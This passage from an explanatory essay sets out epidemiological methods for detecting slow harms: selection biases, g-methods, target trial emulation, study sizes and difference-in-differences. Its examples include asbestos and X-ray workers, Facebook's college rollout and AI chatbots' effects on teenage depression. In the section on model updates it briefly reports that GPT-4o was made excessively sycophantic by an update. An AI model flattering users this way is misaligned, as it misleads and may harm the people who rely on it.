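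Their other case, deepfakes, has no mandatory record to check against. They estimated exposure from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. The result held when they changed the model's settings, which Abraham and colleagues take as evidence that it is a defensible input for experts. But a method can give the same wrong answer under many settings. The method did little better than chance on cars, the only subject where they could check it, even though crashes have known dates and usually leave a damaged car.

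## Why can a harmed group look healthy, and a healthy one look harmed?

Even with a complete count of cases and an accurate measure of exposure, researchers cannot detect a harm without comparing the exposed people with somebody else, and people do not end up in a job at random. Employees have to be fit enough to work, so they tend to be healthier than the general population. This healthy worker effect, already visible among the New York insulators, can hide a harm completely. Suppose a firm's employees would normally die at 80% of the national rate for their age, but the work raises their death rate by a fifth. Their standardised mortality ratio (SMR) is then 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. Where national rates predict 1,000 deaths, 960 employees die, and the firm can truthfully say that its workers do slightly better than average. But only 800 would have died in a harmless job, so the work accounts for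 the other 160.

### The men of Asbest

The Russian town of Asbest has the world's largest working open-pit mine for white asbestos. Olsson, Schüz and colleagues (2025), in *Cause-specific mortality among workers in asbestos mining and enrichment factories*, compared deaths among 30,445 people who had worked in the mine and its factories with deaths in the surrounding region from 1980 to 2015. Among the men, 8,082 died, compared with about 9,400 expected from regional rates, a standardized mortality ratio (SMR) of 0.86. But 556 men died of lung cancer, compared with about 463 expected, an SMR of 1.20. Total deaths were about 1,300 lower than expected, which hid about 93 excess deaths from lung cancer.

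The lung cancer ratio also rose with the amount of dust the men had breathed. It was 1.02 in the lowest exposure group, then 1.11, then 1.26, and 1.30 (margin of error 1.07 to 1.57) in the highest.

Olsson and colleagues attribute the low overall death rate mainly to the company hiring healthy people and giving them regular medical checks. To correct for this, they divided the ratio for each disease by the ratio for all deaths, which raised the lung cancer figure to 1.39. The correction is right only if selection lowered the risk of every disease equally. It probably didn't, because a doctor examining a young applicant may detect a weak heart but not the lung cancer he will have at 64. If the workers smoked about as much as other men in the region, the true figure is probably between 1.20 and 1.39.

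Comparing workers with one another avoids the problem of who gets hired. In an earlier analysis of the same workers, the most exposed men had 1.40 times the lung cancer death rate of the least exposed. But the death rate from all causes fell as dust exposure rose. Asbestos dust does not prolong life, so another kind of selection must have affected the comparison.

Selection can also make a healthy group look ill, especially if its members have more medical tests than other people. In *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects in a cohort of medical radiation workers* (2024), Lee, Jeong and colleagues followed 93,918 South Koreans who worked with diagnostic X-rays. The women's death rate from cancer was 0.71 times the national rate, but doctors diagnosed solid tumours in them 1.11 times as often as in other women. Nearly half of these tumours were in the thyroid, where screening finds many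 that might never have caused trouble. Without thyroid cancer, the diagnosis ratio was 0.94.

### Who stays in the job

Selection continues after hiring. At the Swedish paper mill, the longest-serving shift workers were probably those healthy enough to carry on. Safety rules can also remove less healthy workers. *Occupational exposures and kidney cancer among 25 000 male offshore petroleum industry workers* reports that offshore oil workers need a new medical certificate every two years. Men can lose the certificate because of high blood pressure, diabetes or excess weight, which are all known or suspected risk factors for kidney cancer. The rule therefore moves men at higher risk of the disease out of exposed work, which can make a harmful exposure look harmless or even protective.

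Workers who leave a job can be much less healthy than those who stay. Keil, Richardson and Troester, in *Healthy Worker Survivor Bias in the Colorado Plateau Uranium Miners Cohort*, found that men who had left uranium mining died at 3.3 times the rate of men still working in it, after adjusting for past radon exposure and other differences.

### Two periods of dusty work

Comparing workers who are in the same state of health does not solve the problem if the job has already damaged their health. Suppose a manager draws lots to put 1,000 men in a dusty job and 1,000 in a clean one. By the end of the first period, half of the men in the dusty job are breathless, compared with a fifth of the others. The men then choose their jobs for the second period. The dusty job pays better, so 80% of the healthy men take it, but only 20% of the breathless men do. Breathlessness adds 20 percentage points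 to a man's risk of dying in the following years, and dusty work in the second period adds 5.

| First period | Health afterwards | Second period | Men | Deaths | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusty | Breathless | Dusty | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Dusty | Breathless | Clean | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Dusty | Well | Dusty | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Dusty | Well | Clean | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Clean | Breathless | Dusty | 40 | 14 | 35% |
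| Clean | Breathless | Clean | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| Clean | Well | Dusty | 640 | 96 | 15% |
| Clean | Well | Clean | 160 | 16 | 10% |

A simple comparison makes the dust look slightly protective. Of the 500 men who did dusty work in both periods, 95 died, or 19%. Of the 320 who did clean work in both, 64 died, or 20%. Most of the men whom the dust had made breathless had moved to clean jobs, so their deaths aren't counted in the group that did dusty work in both periods.

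Adjusting for health gives a different wrong answer. Among breathless men, the risk is 35% for those who did dusty work in both periods and 30% for those who did clean work in both. Among healthy men, the risks are 15% and 10%. Dusty work therefore appears to add 5 percentage points to the risk in both groups, but its full effect is 11 points. The other 6 points come from dust making men breathless, which a comparison between men in the same state of health leaves out.

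There would be another error in real data. Breathless men from the clean job must be breathless for some reason other than the dust, perhaps heavy smoking, which may itself kill them. Comparing them with men made breathless by the dust would make the dust look less dangerous than it is.

### Robins's g-methods

In 1986 James Robins, an American epidemiologist, published a way round this problem, and he and others developed it into a family of techniques called g-methods. They estimate how many men would have died if all 2,000 had done dusty work in both periods, and how many if none had. The g-formula does this by averaging the risks for breathless and healthy men:

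1. Find the share of men who became breathless after a first period of dusty work. It is 50%.
2. Take the risks for men who then did dusty work again, which are 35% for the breathless and 15% for the healthy.
3. Average these risks, using the shares from step 1: 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 15% = 25%.
4. Do the same for clean work: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%.

The difference is 11 points. Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer by counting some men more than once:

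1. Find each man's chance of getting the second job he actually had, given his health. For dusty work it is 20% for breathless men and 80% for healthy men.
2. Give each man a weight of one divided by that chance. A breathless man who stayed in dusty work counts as five men, and a healthy one as 1.25.
3. Add up the men who did dusty work in both periods. The 100 breathless men now count as 500, with 175 deaths, and the 400 healthy men also count as 500, with 75 deaths. The risk is 250 in 1,000, or 25%.
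4. Do the same for the men who did clean work in both periods. They count as 1,000 men with 140 deaths, or 14%.

The few breathless men who stayed in dusty work thus stand in for the many who left it.

Ordinary methods can also err in the other direction. *An Introduction to G Methods* (Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, 2017) uses invented data on a million HIV patients who could be treated in either or both of two periods. Treatment in both periods raised their count of immune cells by 50 per cubic millimetre. A simple comparison put the rise at 60.9, and adjusting for the amount of virus in the blood between the two periods put it at 42.6. The g-methods gave the correct 50.0.

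These calculations work only if the records include everything that affected both the choice of job and the risk of death. If heavy drinkers were more likely to leave and nobody recorded drinking, the answer would be wrong. Each kind of worker must also appear in each kind of job. That is impossible in a factory because people who have left can no longer breathe its dust at work, so weighting can give biased results.

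### Asbestos, arsenic and X-rays

For this reason, many occupational studies use a third g-method, g-estimation. The analyst guesses how much the exposure shortens life and uses the guess to calculate how long each worker would have lived without the exposure. If the guess is right, these hypothetical lifespans should be unrelated to exposure among otherwise similar workers. The analyst tries different guesses until the relationship between lifespan and exposure disappears.

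Naimi (2014) applied this method to 2,564 people hired by a South Carolina asbestos textile factory between 1940 and 1965. A standard analysis suggested that each additional 100 fibre/ml-years of exposure shortened the time to death from lung cancer by 12%. Adjusting for whether people were still employed made almost no difference. With g-estimation the figure was 43%, with a margin of error from 4% to 67%. The method removed a bias but made the estimate much less precise, and the wide range includes the standard estimate. The records also had no information on smoking.

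An analyst can apply the g-formula to a whole working life by simulating one. In *Reassessing the Link between Airborne Arsenic Exposure among Anaconda Copper Smelter Workers*, Keil and Richardson (2016) studied 8,014 men in Montana. They estimated how past exposure affected each man's chances of leaving work, returning and dying, then simulated the men's lives with and without arsenic. In the simulation without arsenic, 441 of every 1,000 men died by the age of 70, and exposure added 22 deaths (margin 10 to 35). Only four of the 22 were from respiratory cancer, the established danger. About seven were from heart disease, which earlier analyses of the same men had not linked to arsenic, but the margin for that figure includes zero. Keil and Richardson warn that their results are not formally comparable with the earlier ones.

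A study of Korean X-ray workers gives reason not to accept every corrected figure. A standard analysis found that men with a lifetime dose above 1 millisievert died at 1.26 times the rate of other men in the study, and g-estimation raised this to 2.55. The higher figure is hard to believe, because nearly three-quarters of the exposed men had received less than 20 millisieverts, roughly what natural background radiation delivers in eight years. That could hardly have more than doubled their death rate, so some other difference between the groups probably remained. For women, g-estimation lowered the ratio from 2.12 to 0.72, though neither figure differs reliably from 1. Lee and colleagues suggest that many healthy women leave work to look after children, which would reverse the usual tendency for healthier people to stay in work.

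*Confounding and the healthy worker survivor effect*, a review of research on medical radiation workers, found that only three of 16 studies had tried to correct for the survivor problem. All three adjusted for length of employment, the kind of adjustment that fails in the example above.

### Lagging the exposure

Asbestos that a man inhaled last year cannot have caused the tumour that killed him this year. Researchers therefore often lag exposure, which means ignoring the most recent years of it. Suppose a man breathed 1 fibre/ml from the beginning of 1950 to the end of 1969. At the end of 1969 his dose was 20 fibre/ml-years, but with a ten-year lag it counts as 10.

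A lag also reduces the survivor problem. Workers who are already ill may move to lighter work in their last few years, and a lagged dose leaves out that change. But a lag can't correct for earlier departures. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* used a lag of 21 years and still could not account for workers who left before then.

Because latency varies by disease, researchers often have to guess the right lag. Olsson and colleagues used a five-year lag, while the South Carolina and Korean studies used ten years. Dividing past exposure into periods is more informative. Keil and colleagues found that radon had its strongest effect on uranium miners' lung cancer deaths 5 to 14 years after exposure, and little or none after 25 years.

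Nobody knows the right lag for harms from AI, so studies should report results for several lags, chosen in advance. For depression, researchers might ignore chatbot use in the three months before the illness began, because a teenager who is becoming depressed may start talking to a chatbot at night. If the association disappears with that lag, either the illness was causing the use or the chatbot does harm that appears quickly and fades. Monthly questions about mood could help distinguish these explanations. Lost skills may need a lag of a year or more.

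### Skilled early adopters

The people who take up AI first are often those who were already doing well. In the survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 20% to 21% of college-educated American adults used generative AI daily, compared with 8% of those without a college education. Educated people also tend to be healthier, so AI users will probably look healthy even if AI is harming them. Korean men who worked with X-rays similarly died at 0.44 times the national rate, though no one thinks the X-rays protected them.

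The same problem arises with skills. Suppose a firm's early adopters of AI get 80% of cases right unaided before they start using it, while their colleagues get 70%. After two years of relying on AI, the adopters' unaided score falls to 74%, and their colleagues' stays the same. A researcher who tests both groups only then will find the AI users ahead and may conclude that AI improves skill. Unaided test scores from before adoption would show the decline. If nobody ran such tests, exam marks or audits of work from before 2022 could at least show whether the adopters were already ahead.

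### Distressed users

Among users of companion chatbots, selection may work in the opposite direction. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study that would measure a year of chatbot use among 13- to 17-year-olds never diagnosed with depression and count new cases. They point out that teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots for support.

This could produce a convincing false alarm. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on mood, and 1,000 of 10,000 such teenagers already feel low. Of those 1,000, 40% start using the chatbot, compared with 10% of the rest. Over the next year, 30% of the low group and 5% of the others become depressed, whether or not they use it. That makes 165 cases among 1,300 users (12.7%) and 585 among 8,700 non-users (6.7%). The harmless chatbot appears to nearly double the risk of depression, even though the study excluded everyone with an earlier diagnosis.

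A mood questionnaire before first use would expose the error, because users and non-users who started with the same mood would have the same risk. Once use has begun, one questionnaire is not enough. If chatbots do lower mood and low mood leads to more use, a simple comparison will exaggerate the harm and adjusting for current mood will understate it, as with the invented HIV patients. Researchers would need to record both use and mood every month or two and apply g-methods.

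Distress can also make a chatbot look helpful. People who turn to one in their worst week will often feel better a month later anyway, so a study that measures only users, before and after, will tend to count natural recovery as a benefit of the chatbot. Comparing users with equally distressed people who didn't use it would reveal this.

Diagnoses may mislead, as they did for the Korean women. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms may see a doctor sooner and receive more diagnoses without being any sicker. Outcomes that depend less on who gets tested, such as deaths and emergency admissions, would help show whether this is happening.

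### People who quit

Platform data don't cover people after they stop using the product. Suppose 100 of 1,000 heavy users become dependent on a chatbot within a year. Sixty of the 100 recognise the problem and delete the app, and 90 of the other 900 also leave. At the end of the year, 40 of the remaining 850 heavy users are dependent. That is 4.7%, less than half the 10% of the original group who became dependent. The data could also overstate dependence, because dependent users may be less likely to leave.

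A count of current members can miss most of the harm to a group. At the South Carolina factory, only four of the 142 workers who died of lung cancer were still employed there when they died. Researchers found the other 138 by tracing former employees through national death records.

A chatbot study would need a list of everyone who opened an account in a given month, including those who later closed it. The company could ask new users for permission to let independent researchers contact them later. The researchers could then ask former users why they left, and measure their health and skills the same way they measure those of current users. A large difference between the two groups would show that studying only current users biases the results, and in which direction.

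### Few people are unexposed

Ambient exposure reaches people who don't use AI. A pupil who never opens a chatbot may be set different work because the rest of the class uses one. Suppose a harm affects 2% of people in a world without AI, 2.5% of non-users in a world with it, and 3% of users. The true rate ratio for users is 1.5, but comparing them with non-users gives 1.2.

Workplace researchers have also had trouble finding unexposed people for comparison. Most of the Russian workers lived in Asbest and breathed dust from the mine at home, so comparing them with their neighbours could have hidden part of the harm. That was one reason the study compared them with the whole region. The Montana smelter had no unexposed workers, so Keil and Richardson had to extrapolate from light exposure to none. If small doses of arsenic are harmless, their estimate of 22 extra deaths is too high.

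Parikh and colleagues recommend comparing countries with different rules on AI. Researchers could also compare schools, hospitals or insurers that adopted it at different times, using records from before adoption. If non-users' results worsen as AI spreads around them, but those of similar people elsewhere do not, the non-users are probably not a clean comparison group. The few people who still avoid AI altogether are increasingly unusual and differ from users in age, income and education. Researchers may therefore learn more from natural experiments, in which people's exposure changes for reasons unrelated to their health or ability.

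## Which study designs could show that AI caused a slow harm?

Natural experiments are one of several ways to find out whether an exposure causes a harm, and none of them gives certainty. Austin Bradford Hill argued in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), his address to the first meeting of the Royal Society of Medicine's Section of Occupational Medicine, that the decisive question is whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the illness occurs. He offered nine "viewpoints" for examining an association, but refused to call them rules because none can settle the matter alone and none is indispensable.

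| Viewpoint | What to look for | Use for slow AI harms |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | A high rate ratio | Limited, because most ratios are probably low |
| Consistency | Similar results from different places and methods | High |
| Specificity | One exposure linked to one disease | Low, unless researchers plan for it |
| Temporality | Exposure before illness | Essential, but hard to establish for mood |
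| Biological gradient | More illness with more exposure | Fair, once researchers agree what a dose is |
| Plausibility | A known mechanism | Low, because most suspicions about AI sound plausible |
| Coherence | No conflict with known facts about the disease | Fair |
| Experiment | Less illness after the exposure stops | High, because companies and governments often change it |
| Analogy | A similar exposure that does harm | Low, because the nearest analogy, social media, is itself in dispute |

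The strength of the association was much of the evidence that asbestos caused disease. Hill made the same point about cigarettes. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine or ten times the rate of non-smokers, and any hidden cause would have had to follow smoking so closely that somebody would have noticed it. Their death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most double that of non-smokers, a difference much easier to attribute to diet or lack of exercise. Most of the feared AI harms probably resemble the coronary thrombosis case, so the study design has to rule out rival explanations.

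Specificity helps least, because depression has many causes and a companion chatbot could affect sleep, schoolwork and friendships as well as mood. Hill warned against relying on it too much, since milk once spread scarlet fever, diphtheria and typhoid, and anyone who insisted on one disease per cause would have wrongly ruled out milk. But his research from 1930 suggests a way to use it. Workers in the dusty cardrooms of Lancashire cotton mills had over three times as much respiratory illness as other mill workers, but no more illness of other kinds. If the difference had arisen only because the cardrooms attracted sickly people, those people should have had more of the other illnesses too. Epidemiologists now use the term "negative-control outcome" for an outcome that the exposure should not affect, and they choose it before looking at the data.

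Repeating a study adds little if the repetition has the same flaw. In one of Hill's examples, researchers ask patients with perforated ulcers about recent crises at home and compare them with patients awaiting hernia operations. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can postpone a hernia operation. Every repetition will therefore link crises to ulcers, even if crises don't cause ulcers. Ten surveys of current chatbot users could also agree and be wrong, because all ten would miss the people who had quit.

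Hill also wanted stronger evidence for some actions than for others. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence and replaced a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or their favourite household fuel. If a chatbot is wrongly suspected of causing harm, reminding users to take a break after two hours inconveniences them little, but banning everyone under 18 could deprive them of a lot. A study too weak to justify the ban may therefore be strong enough to justify the reminder.

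### Time zero

A prospective cohort study records exposure before anyone falls ill, so it establishes that the exposure came first. To conclude that the exposure caused a difference in illness, researchers must assume that they have measured everything that influences both exposure and illness, and that the people who drop out don't distort the comparison.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 (37.1%) completed a second survey about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. If depressed users were less likely to reply, the second survey would understate the harm, much as company logs do when dependent users delete the app. The paper applies a statistical correction for dropout, but the correction depends on assumptions about the 743 people who didn't complete the second survey.

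Those participants were also active users when the study began, so anyone who had already quit because of harm was missing. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in research on hormone therapy. One study found less coronary heart disease among women already taking hormones than among women who were not, but a later randomised trial found more disease in the hormone group. When another team reanalysed the first study's data and compared women who had just started hormones with women who had not, it found an increase similar to the trial's. The original group of hormone users had included too few of the women whom the therapy harmed early on.

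The reanalysis is an example of target trial emulation. Researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer their question, including who may join, which courses of action to compare and which outcomes to count. They then follow it as closely as they can in observational data. In a trial, each person qualifies, joins a group and comes under observation at the same moment, which epidemiologists call time zero. In observational data, researchers have to choose that moment, and they often choose badly. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies in which 70% had at least one bias introduced by the study's design.

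A common mistake is to define the groups by what people did after time zero. Anyone who received a treatment six months after diagnosis must have survived those six months, so counting them in the treatment group from diagnosis includes a period in which they could not have died. Hansford, Islam and colleagues report that this error, called immortal time bias, made an ovarian cancer chemotherapy look strongly beneficial, with a hazard ratio (similar to a rate ratio) of 0.56. An analysis that copied a real trial's design gave 1.12, which agreed with the trial's result.

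The same error could make a harmful chatbot look protective. Suppose 10,000 teenagers start using one and 10,000 do not, and within a year 240 of the first group and 200 of the second become depressed. Half of the 240 stop using the chatbot when they become depressed. A researcher who defines users as people who used the chatbot for the full 12 months will count 120 cases among 9,880 users (1.2%) and 320 among the 10,120 others (3.2%).

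Target trial emulation prevents such mistakes, but it cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulated results with those of the real trials. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation closely matched the trial's design. Agreement would probably be weaker for AI, because 99 of the 106 pairs concerned drugs, and the review excluded behavioural and educational interventions as too hard to standardise or measure. In *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, Vart (2026) objects to the word "emulation" because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding.

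### Chatbots and teenage depression: a full design

The study of teenage depression that Parikh and colleagues sketch specifies the age range, the measures of use, the outcome and the confounders. A complete protocol also needs a comparison, a time zero and a check for hidden differences. One workable version is as follows:

| Part of the protocol | Choice |
|---|---|
| Who may join | Aged 13–17, with no earlier diagnosis of depression and a score below 11 on the PHQ-A, a depression questionnaire for adolescents |
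| Courses of action | Start talking to a chatbot about personal matters at least three days a week, or do not start |
| Time zero | The month in which a teenager starts, and the same month for those who do not |
| Measure of use | Questionnaires and the phone's record of app use |
| Outcome | A PHQ-A score of 11 or more, or a doctor's diagnosis, within 12 months |
| Confounders | Earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use, relationships with peers |
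| Negative controls | Diagnoses of ear infections, and trouble with friends in the year before time zero |

The starting score supplements Parikh and colleagues' criteria because many depressed teenagers have never had a diagnosis. Researchers would enrol teenagers before they used chatbots in this way and question them every month, treating each month as a small separate trial. A girl who starts in March would count as a non-starter in the January and February trials and as a starter in the March trial. The researchers would then pool the trials and compare starters with non-starters who had similar moods, families and friendships in the preceding months.

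Some of the non-starters will take up chatbots later in the year. If researchers keep them in their original group, as trials usually do, the estimate will understate the effect of sustained use. Researchers need another technique to compare amounts of use, such as staying under an hour a day versus exceeding an hour a day within three months, because nobody knows at time zero who will become a heavy user.

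1. They enter each new user twice, once under each course of action.
2. They stop following a copy when the teenager's behaviour no longer fits it. The light-use copy ends when she first exceeds an hour, and the heavy-use copy ends after three months if she has not.
3. They give extra weight to the remaining copies that resemble the ones that ended, as in the g-methods.

If she becomes depressed in the second month without having exceeded the hour, her case counts in both groups, so the period before the groups could be told apart doesn't favor either one.

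Teenagers who start talking to chatbots may be lonelier than those who don't, in ways that questionnaires miss. A second comparison group could be teenagers who take up another absorbing app, such as a multiplayer game, in the same month. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used a similar approach with Reddit posts from the year before and the year after people engaged with AI companions. It compared these people with users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had used neither. If new gamers and new chatbot users had the same raised risk of depression, the explanation would more likely be lost sleep or existing loneliness than anything the chatbot wrote.

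The negative controls test for particular biases. If starters come from families that go to the doctor more readily, they will have more diagnosed ear infections as well as more diagnosed depression. A rate ratio of 1.2 for depression would be weak evidence that the chatbot caused harm if the ratio for ear infections were also 1.2. If starters were already falling out with their friends before time zero, the chatbot can't have caused that. Passing these tests would not prove the groups comparable, since a negative control can reveal only the biases that affect it.

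### How many teenagers?

Suppose 2.0% of teenagers who don't start become depressed each year, and chatbot use raises this to 2.4%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The bell curve turns those two choices into the numbers 0.84 and 1.96. With r₁ and r₀ as the yearly rates in the two groups:

person-years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₀) / (r₁ − r₀)²

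= 7.84 × 0.044 / 0.004² ≈ 21,600

Such a study would expect about 518 cases among users and 432 among the others. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 31, and the expected difference of 86 is 2.8 times that. Detecting a doubling of the risk would take about 1,200 person-years per group, whereas detecting a 10% rise would take about 82,000. To detect the 20% rise in a random sample where one teenager in ten used chatbots this way, researchers would need about 12,800 person-years among users and 115,600 among the rest. The 2% yearly rate among non-users is an assumption, and regular questionnaires might find more cases than doctors do. If the yearly rates were 5% among non-users and 6% among users, about 8,600 person-years per group would be enough.

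Randomised trials solve the problem of selection, because chance decides who is exposed, but the trials so far have been tiny by this standard. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes one in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days, or about 75 person-years in total. At a rate of 2% a year, one or two of them would become depressed during the trial. To detect the rise from 2.0% to 2.4% a year, a 28-day trial would need roughly 560,000 participants. Hill complained that researchers often "deduce 'no difference' from 'no significant difference'", and readers could easily make that mistake if a trial of 981 people found no extra depression. Parikh and colleagues compare short experiments with studying diet by measuring a single laboratory meal.

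Small trials are much better at detecting a change in an average than a change in the share of people above a cut-off. If depression scores follow a bell curve and 2% of teenagers are above the cut-off, raising everyone's score by 0.08 standard deviations would put 2.4% above it. A trial could detect that shift in the average with about 2,450 people per group. Comparing averages fails if a chatbot badly harms a few vulnerable users and doesn't affect the rest, since the average would hardly change. The trial must also last long enough for the harm to develop.

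In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty services. Participants had to be willing to abstain for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. The two-week group became less lonely, but only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey two weeks after the intervention. Keeping 2,450 people off AI for a year at the same rate would cost $5.1 million in payments alone. Such a trial would also measure the effects of stopping on established users, which may differ from the effects of starting on new users.

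Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign 13-year-olds to a simulated partner for a year. But a company could offer a new safeguard, such as a night-time limit, to a randomly chosen half of its users and let independent researchers question both groups a year later. For a service with millions of users, 43,200 participants would be a modest number. The trial would measure the safeguard's effect, which a regulator needs to know before requiring it.

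### Facebook reaches the colleges

When researchers cannot randomise who gets a product, they can use difference-in-differences if the product reaches similar places at different times. This method compares the change in places that have just got the product with the change over the same period in places that have not. If depression rose from 25% to 29% in the first group and from 25% to 27% in the second, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. Researchers must assume parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the product.

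Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, applied this to Facebook, which opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted one college after another and checked students' college email addresses. Braghieri and colleagues worked out when Facebook reached each of 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which listed the newest colleges. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 answers to a student health survey that had asked the same questions from 2000 to 2008.

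The survey did not ask whether students used Facebook, so the study compared colleges with and without access. Access worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, a ratio of only 1.08. Braghieri and colleagues could detect this effect because depression was common, the survey was very large and Facebook spread fast. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges to get access had 86 users for every 100 undergraduates.

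The colleges that got Facebook early were more selective, and their students already had worse mental health. The method compares each group of colleges with its own past, so such fixed differences do not bias the estimate, but different trends would. Braghieri and colleagues therefore checked whether the groups had been diverging before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed for different lengths of time, which does not require colleges to have parallel trends. The harm grew with longer exposure, consistent with Hill's gradient.

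This is good evidence that early Facebook harmed students' mental health, but it applies to a product that no longer exists. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a critical commentary, points out that the site then had no content feed or general photo sharing. The survey answers were also self-reported, and on average only 37% of invited students responded. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the later rise in severe depression among students, but they acknowledge that this figure depends on relatively strong assumptions.

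When a product reaches different places at different times, the standard calculation can miss a slow harm. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a study of data centres' effect on power demand, explains that this calculation uses places that already have the product as a comparison for places that get it later. Suppose an AI tutor lowers unaided test scores by one point in each year of use. If school A adopts it in 2024 and school B in 2025, both lose a point during 2025, so comparing their losses that year shows no harm. Newer methods compare each school only with schools that have not yet adopted the tutor. Braghieri and colleagues checked their results with several of these methods.

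Companies' purchasing calendars can serve the same purpose as Facebook's list of colleges. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 firms that already used GitHub, a platform for managing software code, when it launched its AI assistant Copilot for companies in January 2023. Early adopters had been hiring more workers before the launch, so comparing them with other firms would have made Copilot look good for employment. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates of the firms' regular contract reviews with GitHub, which the firms had set before Copilot existed. A year after their reviews, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

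Firms hired fewer technical staff after their reviews. The reviews led only a minority of these firms to adopt Copilot, so the average fall understates the effect on that minority. Dividing the fall by the difference in adoption estimates that effect, provided that reviews affect hiring only through Copilot. Raymond and Dillon tested this assumption with negative controls. Reviews before Copilot's launch made no difference to technical hiring, and later reviews made no difference to the hiring of accountants.

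Other AI studies have had to rely on weaker comparisons. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares how grades changed after ChatGPT's release in courses where AI could easily do the work and in courses where it could not. Lecturers have since changed their rules and grading. If they did so mainly in the first kind of course, the comparison can't separate the effect of those changes from the effect of AI.

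The choice of comparison group can determine a study's result. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts in communities whose questions a chatbot could answer rose by 5.1% relative to its comparison communities (margin of error −3.4% to +13.5%). An earlier study reported an 8.3% fall in Reddit advice communities. Before trusting either figure, one would want to see whether it holds with a different comparison group.

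### When one person's use affects another

Comparing individuals works only if one person's exposure doesn't affect another person's outcome. Epidemiologists call such an effect interference, and AI can cause it. Parikh and colleagues point out that algorithms learn from collective behaviour, so one person's use can change what their peers see. A teenager who talks to a chatbot every evening may also stop ringing a friend. If the friend becomes lonelier, comparing the two will understate the harm, as it would with other ambient exposures.

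Interference can exaggerate an effect too. If a firm with AI takes 100 contracts from a rival without it, the gap between them widens by 200 although the total is unchanged. Raymond and Dillon warn that their comparison of firms cannot show what happened to employment in the whole economy. Rejected applicants may have found jobs at smaller firms, and firms that expanded with the help of AI may have done so by taking business from competitors.

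Studies can capture effects that spread between people by comparing groups large enough to contain most of the people who affect one another, such as schools, firms or regions. Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges, so their estimates include the effect on students who had no account but whose friends did. Experiments that pay scattered individuals to give up social media miss that effect.

Comparing groups requires many more people, because pupils at the same school resemble each other, so each additional pupil adds less information. Statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ measures how alike they are. With 200 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is about 3. The depression study would need about 64,600 person-years on each side, or 323 schools followed for a year.

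Effects can also spread between groups. *When Less Is More* (2026) studied a bank that cut its target for employees' AI use from 200 queries to 100, at different times in 42 branches. The study checked that the branches' earlier characteristics did not predict when the change came. It also had to consider spillovers, since staff in one branch may talk to staff in another. A study comparing schools would have the same problem, because teenagers have friends at other schools. Regions would be better units, but there are far fewer of them.

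### Model updates and Italy's ban

Some changes reach everyone at once and leave no group for comparison. Researchers can then use an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend and looks for a departure from it:

outcome = a + b × time + c × (1 after the change, 0 before) + d × time since the change

Here a is the starting level, b is the old trend, c is a sudden jump and d is a change in the slope. Treating c or d as an effect of the change assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time.

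*Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) tracked the share of medical preprints on medRxiv that frequently used the em dash, a punctuation mark associated with AI-written text. The share stayed around 4% for three quarters after ChatGPT appeared, doubled in 2024 and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025, so the effect was a change in slope (d) and not a jump (c). A slow harm would be even harder to date, because the delay before people fell ill would add to the delay before they took up the technology.

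Model updates have more precise dates, but companies may change several things at once. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports, notes that OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic. ChatGPT gained memory across conversations the same month. A before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of sycophancy, memory and growth in use.

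Some changes show up quickly in online forums. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release and long before the subject attracted wide public attention. Publicity is therefore unlikely to have caused the initial rise, but the posts can't be used to determine how many users were attached to the model or whether it harmed them. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) measured the daily mood and topics of a forum for people with AI partners before and after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Daily data are suited to detecting distress that appears within days, such as grief over a changed companion, but are of little use for detecting a depression that takes a year to develop.

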